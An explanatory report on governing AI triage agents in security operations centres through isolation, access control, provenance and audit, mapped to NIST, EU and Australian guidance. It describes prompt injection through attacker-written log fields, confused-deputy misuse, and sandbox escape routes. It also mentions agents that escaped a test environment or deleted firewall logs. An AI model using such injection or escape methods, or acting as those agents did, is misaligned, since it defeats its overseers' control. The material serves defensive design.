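# Isolation, access control, provenance and audit for AI agents and AI analysis tools in security teams

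## What isolation, access control, provenance and audit mean for AI in security work

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Much of the team's work is reviewing alerts. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from servers, laptops and cloud services and raises an alert when something looks wrong. An analyst then has to work out whether the alert points to an intrusion. Large language models now do part of this review, and in some products they also carry out part of the response. They therefore need access to sensitive records and sometimes have control over the organisation's machines. Security teams govern them with four controls that originated decades before language models: isolation, access control, provenance and audit.

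An *analytic component* is an AI model that reads data and returns a score, label or summary but takes no action itself. An *AI agent* is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human intervention. SOCs use both. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, proposes a single use case for systems that "either take or recommend security actions". It rates the use case's risk as elevated because security data is sensitive.

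### How an agent is put together

The language model inside an agent only produces text, and ordinary software does the rest. The software gives the model a prompt built from the developer's instructions, the user's request and any other material the task needs. If the reply contains a *tool call*, a request to run a program, query a database or use an outside service, the software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. According to Booth and colleagues, an agent may fetch tools and resources for the model several times before it returns an answer. Many agents find and call their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

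Memory is information the software keeps from earlier steps or sessions and puts back into the prompt. Outside data, such as web pages, documents and log entries, usually arrives as the result of a tool call. Both end up in the same prompt as the developer's instructions, so a stored note or a retrieved document can change what the model does next, just as those instructions can.

### A system for triaging alerts

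A triage system in a company's SOC, for example, might have an analytic part and an agentic part. When the SIEM raises an alert, software looks up the alert's network addresses in published threat reports and the affected computer in an asset list, which records each machine's purpose and owner. The analytic part is a model that reads the alert and the lookup results and writes a summary for the analyst on duty. The agentic part is a second model that reads the alert and the summary and can call a tool that cuts a computer off from the network.

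Vendors call that last action device isolation, which is unrelated to isolating the AI component. Microsoft's training page *Explain device actions* describes it as disconnecting a compromised computer from the network while keeping its connection to the security service, so that monitoring continues. This is meant to stop an intruder from controlling the machine, copying data out or moving on to other computers. If the alert was false, the action can disrupt legitimate work, since a payroll server cannot run the payroll without a network connection.

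Products with these pieces are on the market. Microsoft sells a triage agent that classifies alerts, explains its verdicts and resolves false alarms. According to Microsoft's documentation, the version for phishing emails runs in the context of a user whom the customer connects to it, and needs permission to read security data and manage alerts. Microsoft has also added device isolation to Defender's automatic responses. These vendor descriptions are good evidence that the design in the example is realistic, but they don't show how well it works.

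Outsiders write some of the text that the triage system reads. A web server logs the address a visitor requested, the text the visitor's browser sent to identify itself and the username the visitor tried. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists these among the fields that an attacker can fill with any text they choose. The attacker needs no password or access to the internal network, because a public server logs any traffic sent to it.

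### The four controls

Isolation settles what a component can reach. The usual means is a *sandbox*, an execution environment that restricts which files, networks and system functions a program can use, often together with *egress control*, which limits where the component may send data. The classic statement of the problem is more than fifty years old. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three channels:

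- storage that another program can read later
- legitimate outputs, such as the bill for the service
- covert channels, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is, which another program can observe

Total isolation, under which a program calls no other program, would block all of these leaks, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. His workable rule was that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. An agent that could call nothing would be useless, so in practice isolating an agent means choosing which calls it may make and either confining or deciding to trust whatever answers them. Lampson also assumed that a confined program keeps no memory between calls, but many agents do.

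Access control determines what a component may do with the things it can reach. The triage agent needs a connection to the service that manages the company's computers, and its permissions determine whether it may use that connection to disconnect a laptop or the payroll server. A system grants permissions to *principals*, which are people, programs or agents that it can identify. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out two rules that are still central to access control. *Least privilege* means that every program and user works with the smallest set of permissions the job requires; current practice adds that they should hold those permissions only for as long as they need them. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. The paper points out that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each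 request, and that it makes reusing an earlier decision suspect, because the requester's authority may have changed since. The paper also recommends that systems refuse access by default, because a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to refuse someone, who then complains, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let someone in unnoticed.

Provenance concerns what a component relied on. The definitions in NIST's *provenance* glossary entry range from simple metadata about the source of data to a full chronology of its origin, ownership and changes. With provenance attached to the triage summary, an analyst can see that one sentence rests on the asset list, which colleagues maintain, and another on text that a stranger sent to a web server. Saltzer and Schroeder described ADEPT, an early shared computer system that carried such information from inputs to outputs. It tracked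 the secrecy classification of all the data that went into a file and gave the file the highest classification among them. With integrity labels, outputs similarly inherit a level of trust from their sources.

Audit concerns what a component did. An *audit record* is a stored entry of who did what, when, to what, under whose authority and with what result. A series of these records forms what NIST calls an *audit trail*, from which an investigator can reconstruct the sequence of activities around an event. The "who" is a principal, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". If three agents share one account, an investigator cannot tell from the log which of them acted.

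Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that records could replace prevention. A thief who forces a locked cabinet leaves visible damage, but a clever intruder on a computer can undo the damage and erase the record of it. Lampson pointed out that a customer has evidence when a program gives wrong answers, but generally sees no sign when it leaks data. Audit is therefore a better remedy for bad outputs than for leaks, which a team has to block beforehand.

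### Why agents strain the controls

The older controls suit programs whose developers wrote all the instructions and can roughly list what the program will do. The first problem with applying them to a language model is that instructions and data arrive in one stream of text.

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the resulting weakness *prompt injection* after Riley Goodside demonstrated it harmlessly. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate an English passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the translation task and give a joke phrase instead, which GPT-3 did. A prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that someone other than the model's user can write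 this text. Anyone who can put text where a model will later retrieve it, such as a web page, an email or a log field, can try to steer the model.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never run the text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why this fix does not work for language models. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions. Developers can train a model to give priority to their own instructions, or they can mark outside text as data. Both measures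 make an attack harder, but David C expects that some risk will always remain and advises designers to limit what a successful injection can do.

The same article calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, a phrase that goes back to an incident Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it and destroyed the billing data.

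The operating system did check the request. It found that the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but the permission that mattered was the user's. The compiler had authority from two sources and could not indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user without a token for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to write to it.

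A *confused deputy* is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges causes to misuse them. The triage agent could become one. A stranger who sends requests to a web server has no right to disconnect the company's computers, but text in those requests could lead the agent to disconnect a healthy one. The permission check would succeed because the agent has the permission. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Applied strictly, it would bar any model that reads web-server alerts from using the disconnection tool. That would be a severe restriction on a triage system, so the system's design depends heavily on who wrote the input.

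Least privilege is hard to apply to an AI agent even without an attacker. An administrator can list the permissions a payroll program needs because it does the same few things every month, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. Booth and colleagues asked the public, as an open question, how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". If the agent has too few permissions, it stalls on unusual incidents, where its help would be most valuable. Granting enough permissions for every incident leaves it with some that it does not need on an ordinary day. Least privilege is fairly easy to set for the triage agent, because its designers gave it only one consequential action, but much harder for an agent that investigates incidents freely.

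A single agent may also act for many people. Suppose ten analysts with different access rights query the same agent, which runs under its own account. Each access check then applies to that account. The log will not show whose request led to an action unless the system also records the *delegation*, meaning that a given analyst let the agent act on their behalf within stated limits. Booth and colleagues add a subtler case, in which the agent combines data from several sources and somebody must decide how sensitive the combined answer is and whether the person asking may see it.

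Six national security agencies warned in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions. This happens partly because models generate text with some randomness. A clean test run is therefore weaker evidence about the next run than it would be for ordinary software. Investigators also cannot count on reproducing a decision by rerunning the agent on the same alert, so the record has to capture what the agent read and did at the time.

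### How a summary does harm

The analytic part of the triage system needs control even though it has no tools, because analysts and the agentic part act on its summaries. Suppose an intruder has taken over a server and the summary describes routine traffic. If an analyst with a long queue closes the alert, or the agentic part leaves the server connected, the intruder keeps the server without anyone having broken the agent's sandbox or widened its permissions. An error in the other direction can take a healthy machine off the network. Withholding tools from the model that reads untrusted text therefore protects less than it seems to when a model with tools relies on its output.

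Pandey and Bhujang point out that a distorted summary or label can delay containment or mislead the analyst even when an assistant's output goes only to people. Of the three tasks they tested, summarising was the easiest to distort, mostly through summaries that left out or played down the attack without declaring it harmless. They tested one small, older model on synthetic logs, so the ranking of tasks may not hold for current systems, but distorted output can mislead an analyst whatever the ranking. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that people over-rely on a model that stands between them and their information, especially when the original is long or hard to check, and a day's worth of server logs is both.

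The surrounding software can also turn a model's judgement into an action. Microsoft's triage agent resolves the alerts it classifies as false alarms, so a wrong label is enough to remove an alert from the queue. Whether a model counts as analytic depends on what happens to its output, and a team can change that with one automation rule, without changing the model or its prompt.

A sandbox and tight permissions do little against a misleading summary. A wrong summary does leave evidence, as Lampson observed of wrong outputs in general, but the evidence is useful only if the SOC has kept the summary together with the alert and the lookups behind it, and somebody compares them. Provenance and audit therefore matter most for the analytic part. For the agentic part, isolation and access control are just as important as provenance and audit, because it has a tool that disconnects computers.

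## What official guidance and standards require

Official texts on these four controls differ in how binding they are. The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act are binding law, although their logging duties do not apply yet. SP 800-53, the US catalogue of security controls, binds federal agencies and applies to many companies through their contracts. Customers ask their suppliers to pass SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Most other guidance is voluntary, including the most detailed official advice on agents.

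### The joint guidance of May 2026

That advice is the joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with five partners. Two are American, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, and the others are the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes and illustrate each with an invented scenario:

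- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, approves payments with the agent's broad permissions, and leaves logs that look legitimate.
- Design and configuration risks come from choices made at set-up. A customer-support agent checks its permissions once, when it starts, and still relies on the old answer after an attacker has compromised one of its components.
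- Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in ways its owners did not intend. An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it", and the agent does both.
- Structural risks come from the links between agents and tools. One agent invents a result, a second accepts it as true, and the error spreads.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace an outcome to its cause, for example because several agents contributed to a payment and each kept its own partial log.

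The classes overlap. The update agent could delete the firewall logs only because it had write access to them, so the scenario is also a privilege problem.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to be a separate principal with its own cryptographic keys or certificate, so that it can prove a request came from it. Operators should keep a registry of authorised agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key not listed. A central *policy decision point*, the service that allows or denies each request, should check identity and permission every time. This long-standing rule, called complete mediation, would have stopped the support agent in the second scenario.

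Credentials should expire when the job is done, and for high-impact actions an agent should receive them only at the moment of use. Agents may not change their own privileges. If an agent delegates a task to another, the delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. In the triage system, the analytic and agentic parts would have separate identities, and the agentic part would get a credential that lets it disconnect one specific computer and expires after a few minutes. Standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE provide many of the mechanisms for this.

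To isolate agents, the agencies recommend placing high-risk agents in separate domains and running agents in enclaves (closed-off parts of a network) with no write access to logs. This stops an agent from erasing its own traces. The surrounding software or the tools can record the agent's actions instead, since every tool call passes through them. In a security operations centre, a triage agent that closes false alarms has to change the status of alerts, which often sit in the same SIEM as the logs. The team then has to separate the alert records that the agent may update from the underlying logs that it may only read.

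The agencies also want a human to review any request to delete logs or audit records before the deletion happens. They add that designers and operators, not the agent, should decide where human approval is required. Otherwise, an agent that misjudged an action as harmless would also skip the review that could have caught the mistake.

On provenance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask operators to log which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. An agent's answers should also show where their main points came from. The recommendation that the model consider how trusted its sources are when it decides is less convincing, because a model that cannot reliably tell instructions from data cannot reliably discount an untrusted source either. Software outside the model therefore has to enforce any rule that matters. The advice to have a second agent check the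 first is also doubtful, because both may read the same poisoned log entry.

The agencies acknowledge that the logs they want are hard to use, because long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make them huge and repetitive. Their remedy, "storage-efficient logging methods", is vague. The guidance also sets no maximum lifetime for credentials and no minimum retention period for logs. It works well as a design checklist, but an auditor would need a more exact standard to pass or fail a system.

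### Low-risk tasks and the push for AI in cyber defence

Early in the joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the triage agent, because it reads sensitive security data and can take a payroll server off the network. But they also include rules for high-stakes actions, which should have both the agreement of several agents and a human's approval. Their advice is softer in the conclusion, where they recommend deploying agents step by step, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks".

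The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, also from May 2026, is far more encouraging about using AI. It describes a SOC platform that correlates data from across the organisation, suppresses false alarms and shows analysts the most urgent incidents. It suggests that when several incidents happen at once, AI could run several response playbooks (prepared response steps) in parallel at machine speed, while people oversee the high-impact decisions. In another scenario, a team that tests the organisation's defences gives a model "relatively broad permissions" over data on system architecture, identities and vulnerabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the joint guidance, which tells organisations never to grant agents broad access, especially to sensitive data.

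The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued another notice on the subject on 24 July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test. The directorate still calls agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and encourages organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges as their confidence grows.

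The three documents are consistent if "low-risk" describes where a team starts. In the May note, the Australian Signals Directorate gives a more useful test for a SOC, which applies to individual actions rather than whole tasks. The directorate says a human should approve actions that are high-impact or "state-changing", and autonomous actions should be narrow, approved in advance and reversible. It is still unclear whether the triage agent could use its one tool without a human approving each use. Disconnecting a laptop changes the state of the network, so a human should approve it, but it is also narrow and easy to reverse, so the agent could act alone if the team had approved the action in advance.

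A team could vary the approval rule by machine, for example by letting the agent disconnect ordinary laptops by itself but requiring an analyst's approval for servers. Wrongly disconnecting a laptop takes some working time from its owner, but wrongly disconnecting the payroll server could cause a missed payday, which reconnecting the server would not undo. This policy makes the asset list a security control, because the agent could disconnect a server without approval if the list wrongly identified it as a laptop.

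Requiring approval also gives an intruder time to keep working while the request waits for an analyst. The joint guidance puts containing risk ahead of efficiency, which is a reasonable default for a procurement agent, but in incident response a delay is itself a security risk. Neither Australian note gives figures for weighing wrongful disconnections against late ones.

The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical standards for Australian government agencies, accepts looser supervision. It suggests a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which AI agents run autonomously while people watch and step in when needed. In return, it asks for auditable reasoning logs and a way to shut agents down quickly.

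### Mapping the controls to SP 800-53

NIST published the current revision of SP 800-53 in 2020, before language-model agents were in common use, but its controls are general enough to cover them. Under NIST's companion guide, assessors examine documents, interview staff and test mechanisms. The table below paraphrases eleven controls. Its last column applies them to the triage example and is not NIST's wording.

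| Purpose | Control | Requirement | Evidence an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | SC-7, Boundary protection | Monitor and control traffic at the system's outer boundary and at key internal ones | Firewall rules listing every destination each part may contact; a test in which the agentic part tried another address and failed |
| Isolation | SC-39, Process isolation | Run each process in its own execution domain | Sandbox settings; a test showing that the analytic part cannot read the agentic part's credentials |
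| Isolation and provenance | AC-4, Information flow enforcement | Let information move only along approved paths | A diagram of the flows from SIEM to summary to agentic part; the rule that checks a summary before the agentic part reads it |
| Access | AC-3, Access enforcement | Enforce the approved permissions | Logged decisions, including a refusal to disconnect a computer outside the agent's scope |
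| Access | AC-6, Least privilege | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need | Each part's permissions, with a reason for every entry and the date of the last review |
| Access | IA-9, Service identification and authentication | Identify and authenticate services before they communicate | A separate certificate for each part; a refused connection from an unregistered service |
| Provenance | SR-4, Provenance | Document and maintain the provenance of systems, components and associated data | The model's supplier and version; the history of changes to the prompts; the sources of the threat reports |
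| Audit | AU-2, Event logging | Decide which events to log and review the choice | The list of logged events, covering lookups, summaries, tool calls and refusals |
| Audit | AU-3, Content of audit records | Record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved | The full record of one disconnection, from the alert to the result |
| Audit | AU-9, Protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion | Permissions showing that neither part can write to the log store; a failed attempt to delete a record and the alert it raised |
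| Audit | AU-10, Non-repudiation | Keep proof that a person, or a process acting for one, took an action | An analyst's signed approval, naming the computer and the action |

An organisation can start from one of NIST's baselines, which are sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact, instead of adopting the whole catalogue. The moderate baseline contains eight of these eleven controls. It leaves out IA-9 (identity of software services) and SR-4 (provenance), which are in no baseline, and AU-10 (proof of who stood behind an action), which is only in the high baseline. All three matter more once agents are involved. An organisation can therefore meet the moderate baseline even if its agents share one account and nobody can show who authorised a disconnection.

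The controls that do apply also fit imperfectly. SR-4 belongs to the catalogue's supply-chain family and mainly concerns where components came from. An auditor would learn from it which company supplied the summarising model, but not which log entry a particular sentence of a summary was based on. AC-16, a control for attaching security attributes to information, comes closer to integrity labels, though it too is outside the baselines. AU-10 is written on the assumption that a process acts for some individual. When an alert starts the triage agent, there is no such individual unless the team has named one in advance.

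### NIST's unfinished work on AI

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through *overlays*. An overlay selects controls for one kind of system, sets their adjustable values and explains how they apply. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five planned use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. The project was called COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents issued before then keep their old wording.

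NIST has published only two drafts for its AI overlays, a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive-AI overlay in January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) proposed five reports, the last of them on agents. It planned to release the first two for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June, and hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. When NIST updated the project page in October, the page still listed neither of the first two reports. Security teams therefore have no draft of the agent overlay to work from, and will probably not have a final version for some time.

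The outline shows how an overlay will read. NIST assumes the organisation already applies the moderate baseline, then adds to it or explains it. For AC-6, the draft extends least privilege to AI agents and other non-human identities and suggests a unique, unshared identity for each service. The list of candidate controls also includes AC-3, AU-2, SC-39, SR-4 and SC-7(10), an addition to SC-7 that deals with data theft. IA-9 and AU-10 are absent, although NIST describes the list as incomplete. If the agent overlay also omitted them, the gap in the moderate baseline would remain.

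The outline advises that software inspect incoming data for system commands, much as programmers detect SQL injection. This can work for the outline's two uses, predictive models that read sensor values or CVs. It would not work well for language models because they take instructions in ordinary English, and an instruction in a log field need not look like a command.

The generative overlay would apply to the part of the triage system that writes summaries, and the agent overlay to the part that disconnects computers. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays this way, so they should eventually cover the analytic part.

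It gets less from NIST's agent identity project. Booth and colleagues proposed the project in February 2026 at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, the NIST centre that builds example systems from commercial products. The project is meant to produce a practical guide to identifying agents, authorising them, delegating authority to them and logging what they do. The three proposed use cases are security agents, office assistants and software development. The scope includes systems that gather further context as they run, process it and perhaps act. It excludes systems that use only a language model and its training data, as well as *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

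The triage system's analytic part is excluded in this way because fixed software does the lookups before the model writes its summary. It would come into scope if the model chose its own queries, even if an analyst still read the result. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a separate consultation that closed in March, had a narrower scope. It covered agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, and generally not chatbots or retrieval systems that do not act autonomously. An agent that only recommends disconnecting a computer is in scope for the identity project but may not have been for the consultation.

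The exclusion makes sense for permissions, since a model that calls no tools needs few of them, but it is harder to defend for provenance. Booth and colleagues want to track prompts and data sources so that an organisation can judge the risk of an agent's next action. The triage agent's main input is a summary from a model outside the project's scope. If tracking starts with the summary, it misses the log entry that a stranger wrote, even though that entry can influence what the agent does. Comments on the paper closed on 2 April 2026, and NIST may still change the scope.

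### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets logging duties for *high-risk* systems, the legal category subject to most of the Act's requirements. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs they control. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.

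The EU AI Act's logging requirements are less exact than those in SP 800-53. Article 12 lists required log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whereas AU-3 specifies what every audit record should contain. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for security work, since some intruders go unnoticed for longer.

None of the three duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products subject to the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 is unchanged, but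 the Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for these products where other EU law protects people at least as well.

The European Union also exempted high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Most security tools will probably not count as high-risk. Annex III covers *safety components* of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, and a recital to the Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Recitals guide interpretation but are not rules. On its help site for the Act, the European Commission gives cybersecurity monitoring of energy-grid networks as an example of an out-of-scope system. The Commission describes a system that watches network traffic, alerts security staff and operates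 independently of the systems that control the physical grid.

An agent that can disconnect computers fits that description less well. If a power company let the triage system disconnect machines in the grid's control room, the system would still serve only cybersecurity, which favours exclusion, but a mistaken disconnection could affect the electricity supply. The European Union's amended definition of a safety component includes components whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety. The company would be wise to get legal advice, or to keep control-room machines out of the agent's reach, which is also better for security.

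Security tools that monitor employees are more likely to be high-risk because Annex III also covers AI for managing workers. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* lists tools that monitor behaviour among the examples. Some SOCs use software that scores each employee's activity to detect a stolen account or a disloyal insider. The Act exempts some low-risk Annex III systems, but not those that profile people, as Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace* explains. Profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's reliability or behaviour. A vendor could argue that the software is meant to protect accounts, not manage staff, but that argument is weaker once a manager uses the scores in a disciplinary case.

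A system outside the critical-infrastructure category may still be high-risk under product law, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) says that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the duties to later guidance. The draft came out on 19 May, two months before the Omnibus narrowed the product route. A product no longer qualifies as high-risk by that route if it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, which should exclude most ordinary security software.

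The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Vendors' main duties under it start on 11 December 2027 and include recording relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it. The law does not require a record of what a model read before it wrote a summary. It puts SIEM systems in a class of important products that face stricter assessment.

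### Audits and standards that customers ask for

A company outside the public sector may first encounter these controls in a customer's questionnaire. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and independent auditors can certify compliance with it. Its controls include keeping event logs at least while an AI system is in use, and documenting how the organisation records the provenance of its data. A certificate shows that the organisation has a process for handling these matters. The organisation may leave out a control if it can justify the omission. It also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a customer has to check that they include the triage product.

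SOC 2 is an American form of audit report in which an independent accountant examines a supplier's controls. (SOC here stands for System and Organization Controls, not security operations centre.) The criteria cover system access and the monitoring of operations, among other things, but they were not written for AI. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 2 report is much better evidence for a control such as log review, which staff can easily set up and then neglect. For both types, the accountant examines the system as the supplier describes it, so if the description leaves out the agent's tool calls, the report won't cover them.

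ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that builds on a voluntary UK code of practice, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It covers analytic components as well as agents, which fills part of the gap left by NIST's identity project. Its requirements include limiting an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs for its function, and logging system and user actions to support investigations. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it.

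Buyers can also set their own terms. The Australian Signals Directorate provides questions to put to vendors of AI security products, and several call for a demonstration where a buyer might otherwise accept a certificate. One is whether the vendor can show how the product logs inputs, decisions and outputs, and how a team would reconstruct them after an incident. Another is whether analysts can trace how a specific input contributed to a recommendation. A buyer of the triage system could make both capabilities a condition of purchase and test them with an alert whose log fields contain a planted instruction. The vendor would then have to show where the instruction entered, whether it changed the summary and what the agentic part did next.

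## How agents are isolated

SP 800-53 requires a separate execution domain for each process, which can mean anything from a few restrictions on one program to a separate computer. The options differ mainly in how much of the *kernel* an agent shares with the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and enforces file and network permissions. Programs send it requests, called *system calls*, whenever they open a file or a network connection. Code that exploits a bug in the host's kernel can escape from any sandbox that relies on that kernel.

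### From restricted processes to separate machines

The table runs roughly from the weakest boundary to the strongest. The first four start-up times come from *Sandlock* (2026), in which Wang and Zheng compared their own process sandbox with the alternatives. The last comes from suppliers' claims in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Anthropic develops the Claude models and several agents built on them.

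| Boundary | What the agent shares with the host | What the boundary assumes | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions on a process | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | No exploitable kernel bug; rules that cover everything sensitive | 6–30 ms |
| Container | The kernel | No exploitable kernel bug; correct set-up by the container software | About 300 ms |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A small part of the kernel, reached indirectly | Sound code in the substitute kernel | About 200 ms |
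| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware, and the program that runs the virtual machine | Sound code in that program | About 100 ms |
| Separate short-lived machine | Nothing on the company's own computers | A trustworthy provider that deletes the machine afterwards | Under a second |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use tools that come with macOS, or that users install on Linux, to restrict the shell commands it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, a restricted command can by default write only to the project folder and a few others, but it can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. The restrictions do not cover the agent's own file tools or the MCP servers on the same machine. They are off until someone turns them on. Even then, if a required component is missing, commands run without them unless an administrator has forbidden that.

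Sandboxes are attractive because they let agents work with fewer interruptions to the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users saw 84% fewer permission prompts once the sandbox was in place. They lost little protection, since they had been approving about 93% of the prompts.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, so that it seems to have a machine to itself, but the container still uses the host's kernel (Sekaran and Selajev, *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*). Docker, the company behind the best-known container software, runs its own agent sandboxes in small virtual machines instead. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counted about 3,500 flaws published in the Linux kernel in the two years to May 2026. Any of them that an ordinary program can trigger is a possible way out of a container. The paper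 also counted four flaws in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and many other products, and all four allowed some kind of escape.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a substitute kernel between the agent's code and the host. The substitute is an ordinary program that answers system calls with its own code. It passes none of them straight through, and it can itself make only a short list of calls to the host, as gVisor's *Security Model* explains. An attacker would therefore have to take over the substitute and then find a second bug within that list. Some software fails under gVisor because it depends on rare kernel features, and some runs more slowly. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, puts the cost at 2–5 ms for each new connection and 20–40% on sequential file reads. The model itself took 500–3,000 ms to respond, so users would hardly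 have noticed.

Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, runs the agent's code in a *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Code that takes over this kernel must also break the host program that runs the virtual machine before it can escape, as *SideKernel* (2026) explains. To keep that program simple, Firecracker imitates only a network card, a disk and a keyboard with one button, according to AWS. *Firecracker* (2020) reported about 3 MB of extra memory per microVM, which lets one host run thousands of them, though disk access was slow at the time.

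Endpoint detection software, which companies run on their computers to spot intruders, cannot detect what an agent does inside a virtual machine. This drawback matters more to security teams than to others. When Anthropic shipped a desktop agent that ran in a virtual machine, customers' security teams asked why their detection software could not monitor it. Anthropic now lets administrators collect the agent's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

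Whether a microVM is stronger than gVisor is disputed. gVisor's developers argue that virtualisation hardware does not make a system safer by itself, because the code that imitates devices has bugs too. The published flaws give them some support. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three flaws in gVisor, none of which allowed an escape, and four in two microVM engines, three of which allowed one, at least potentially. These numbers are too small to settle the dispute, and they depend on how hard people have looked for flaws. The study's more useful finding for a buyer is that two of the five products tested had gone more than a year without updating the isolation engine they shipped by default.

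The last option moves the agent off the company's computers to a machine that exists for one job. Docker sells this as a hosted service built on microVMs, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026). An attacker who escaped the microVM would be on the provider's hardware. But the agent loses access to local files, and the customer has to send the provider any data the job needs. A SOC may be unwilling to send its logs.

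The start-up times in the table leave out most of the wait, which is the time needed to load the agent's software into the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a container whose software was not yet on the host. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack one layer of Python packages. Restoring a saved copy of memory with a package already loaded took 0.29–0.42 seconds. A team that prepares the software in advance can therefore usually use a stronger boundary without too long a wait.

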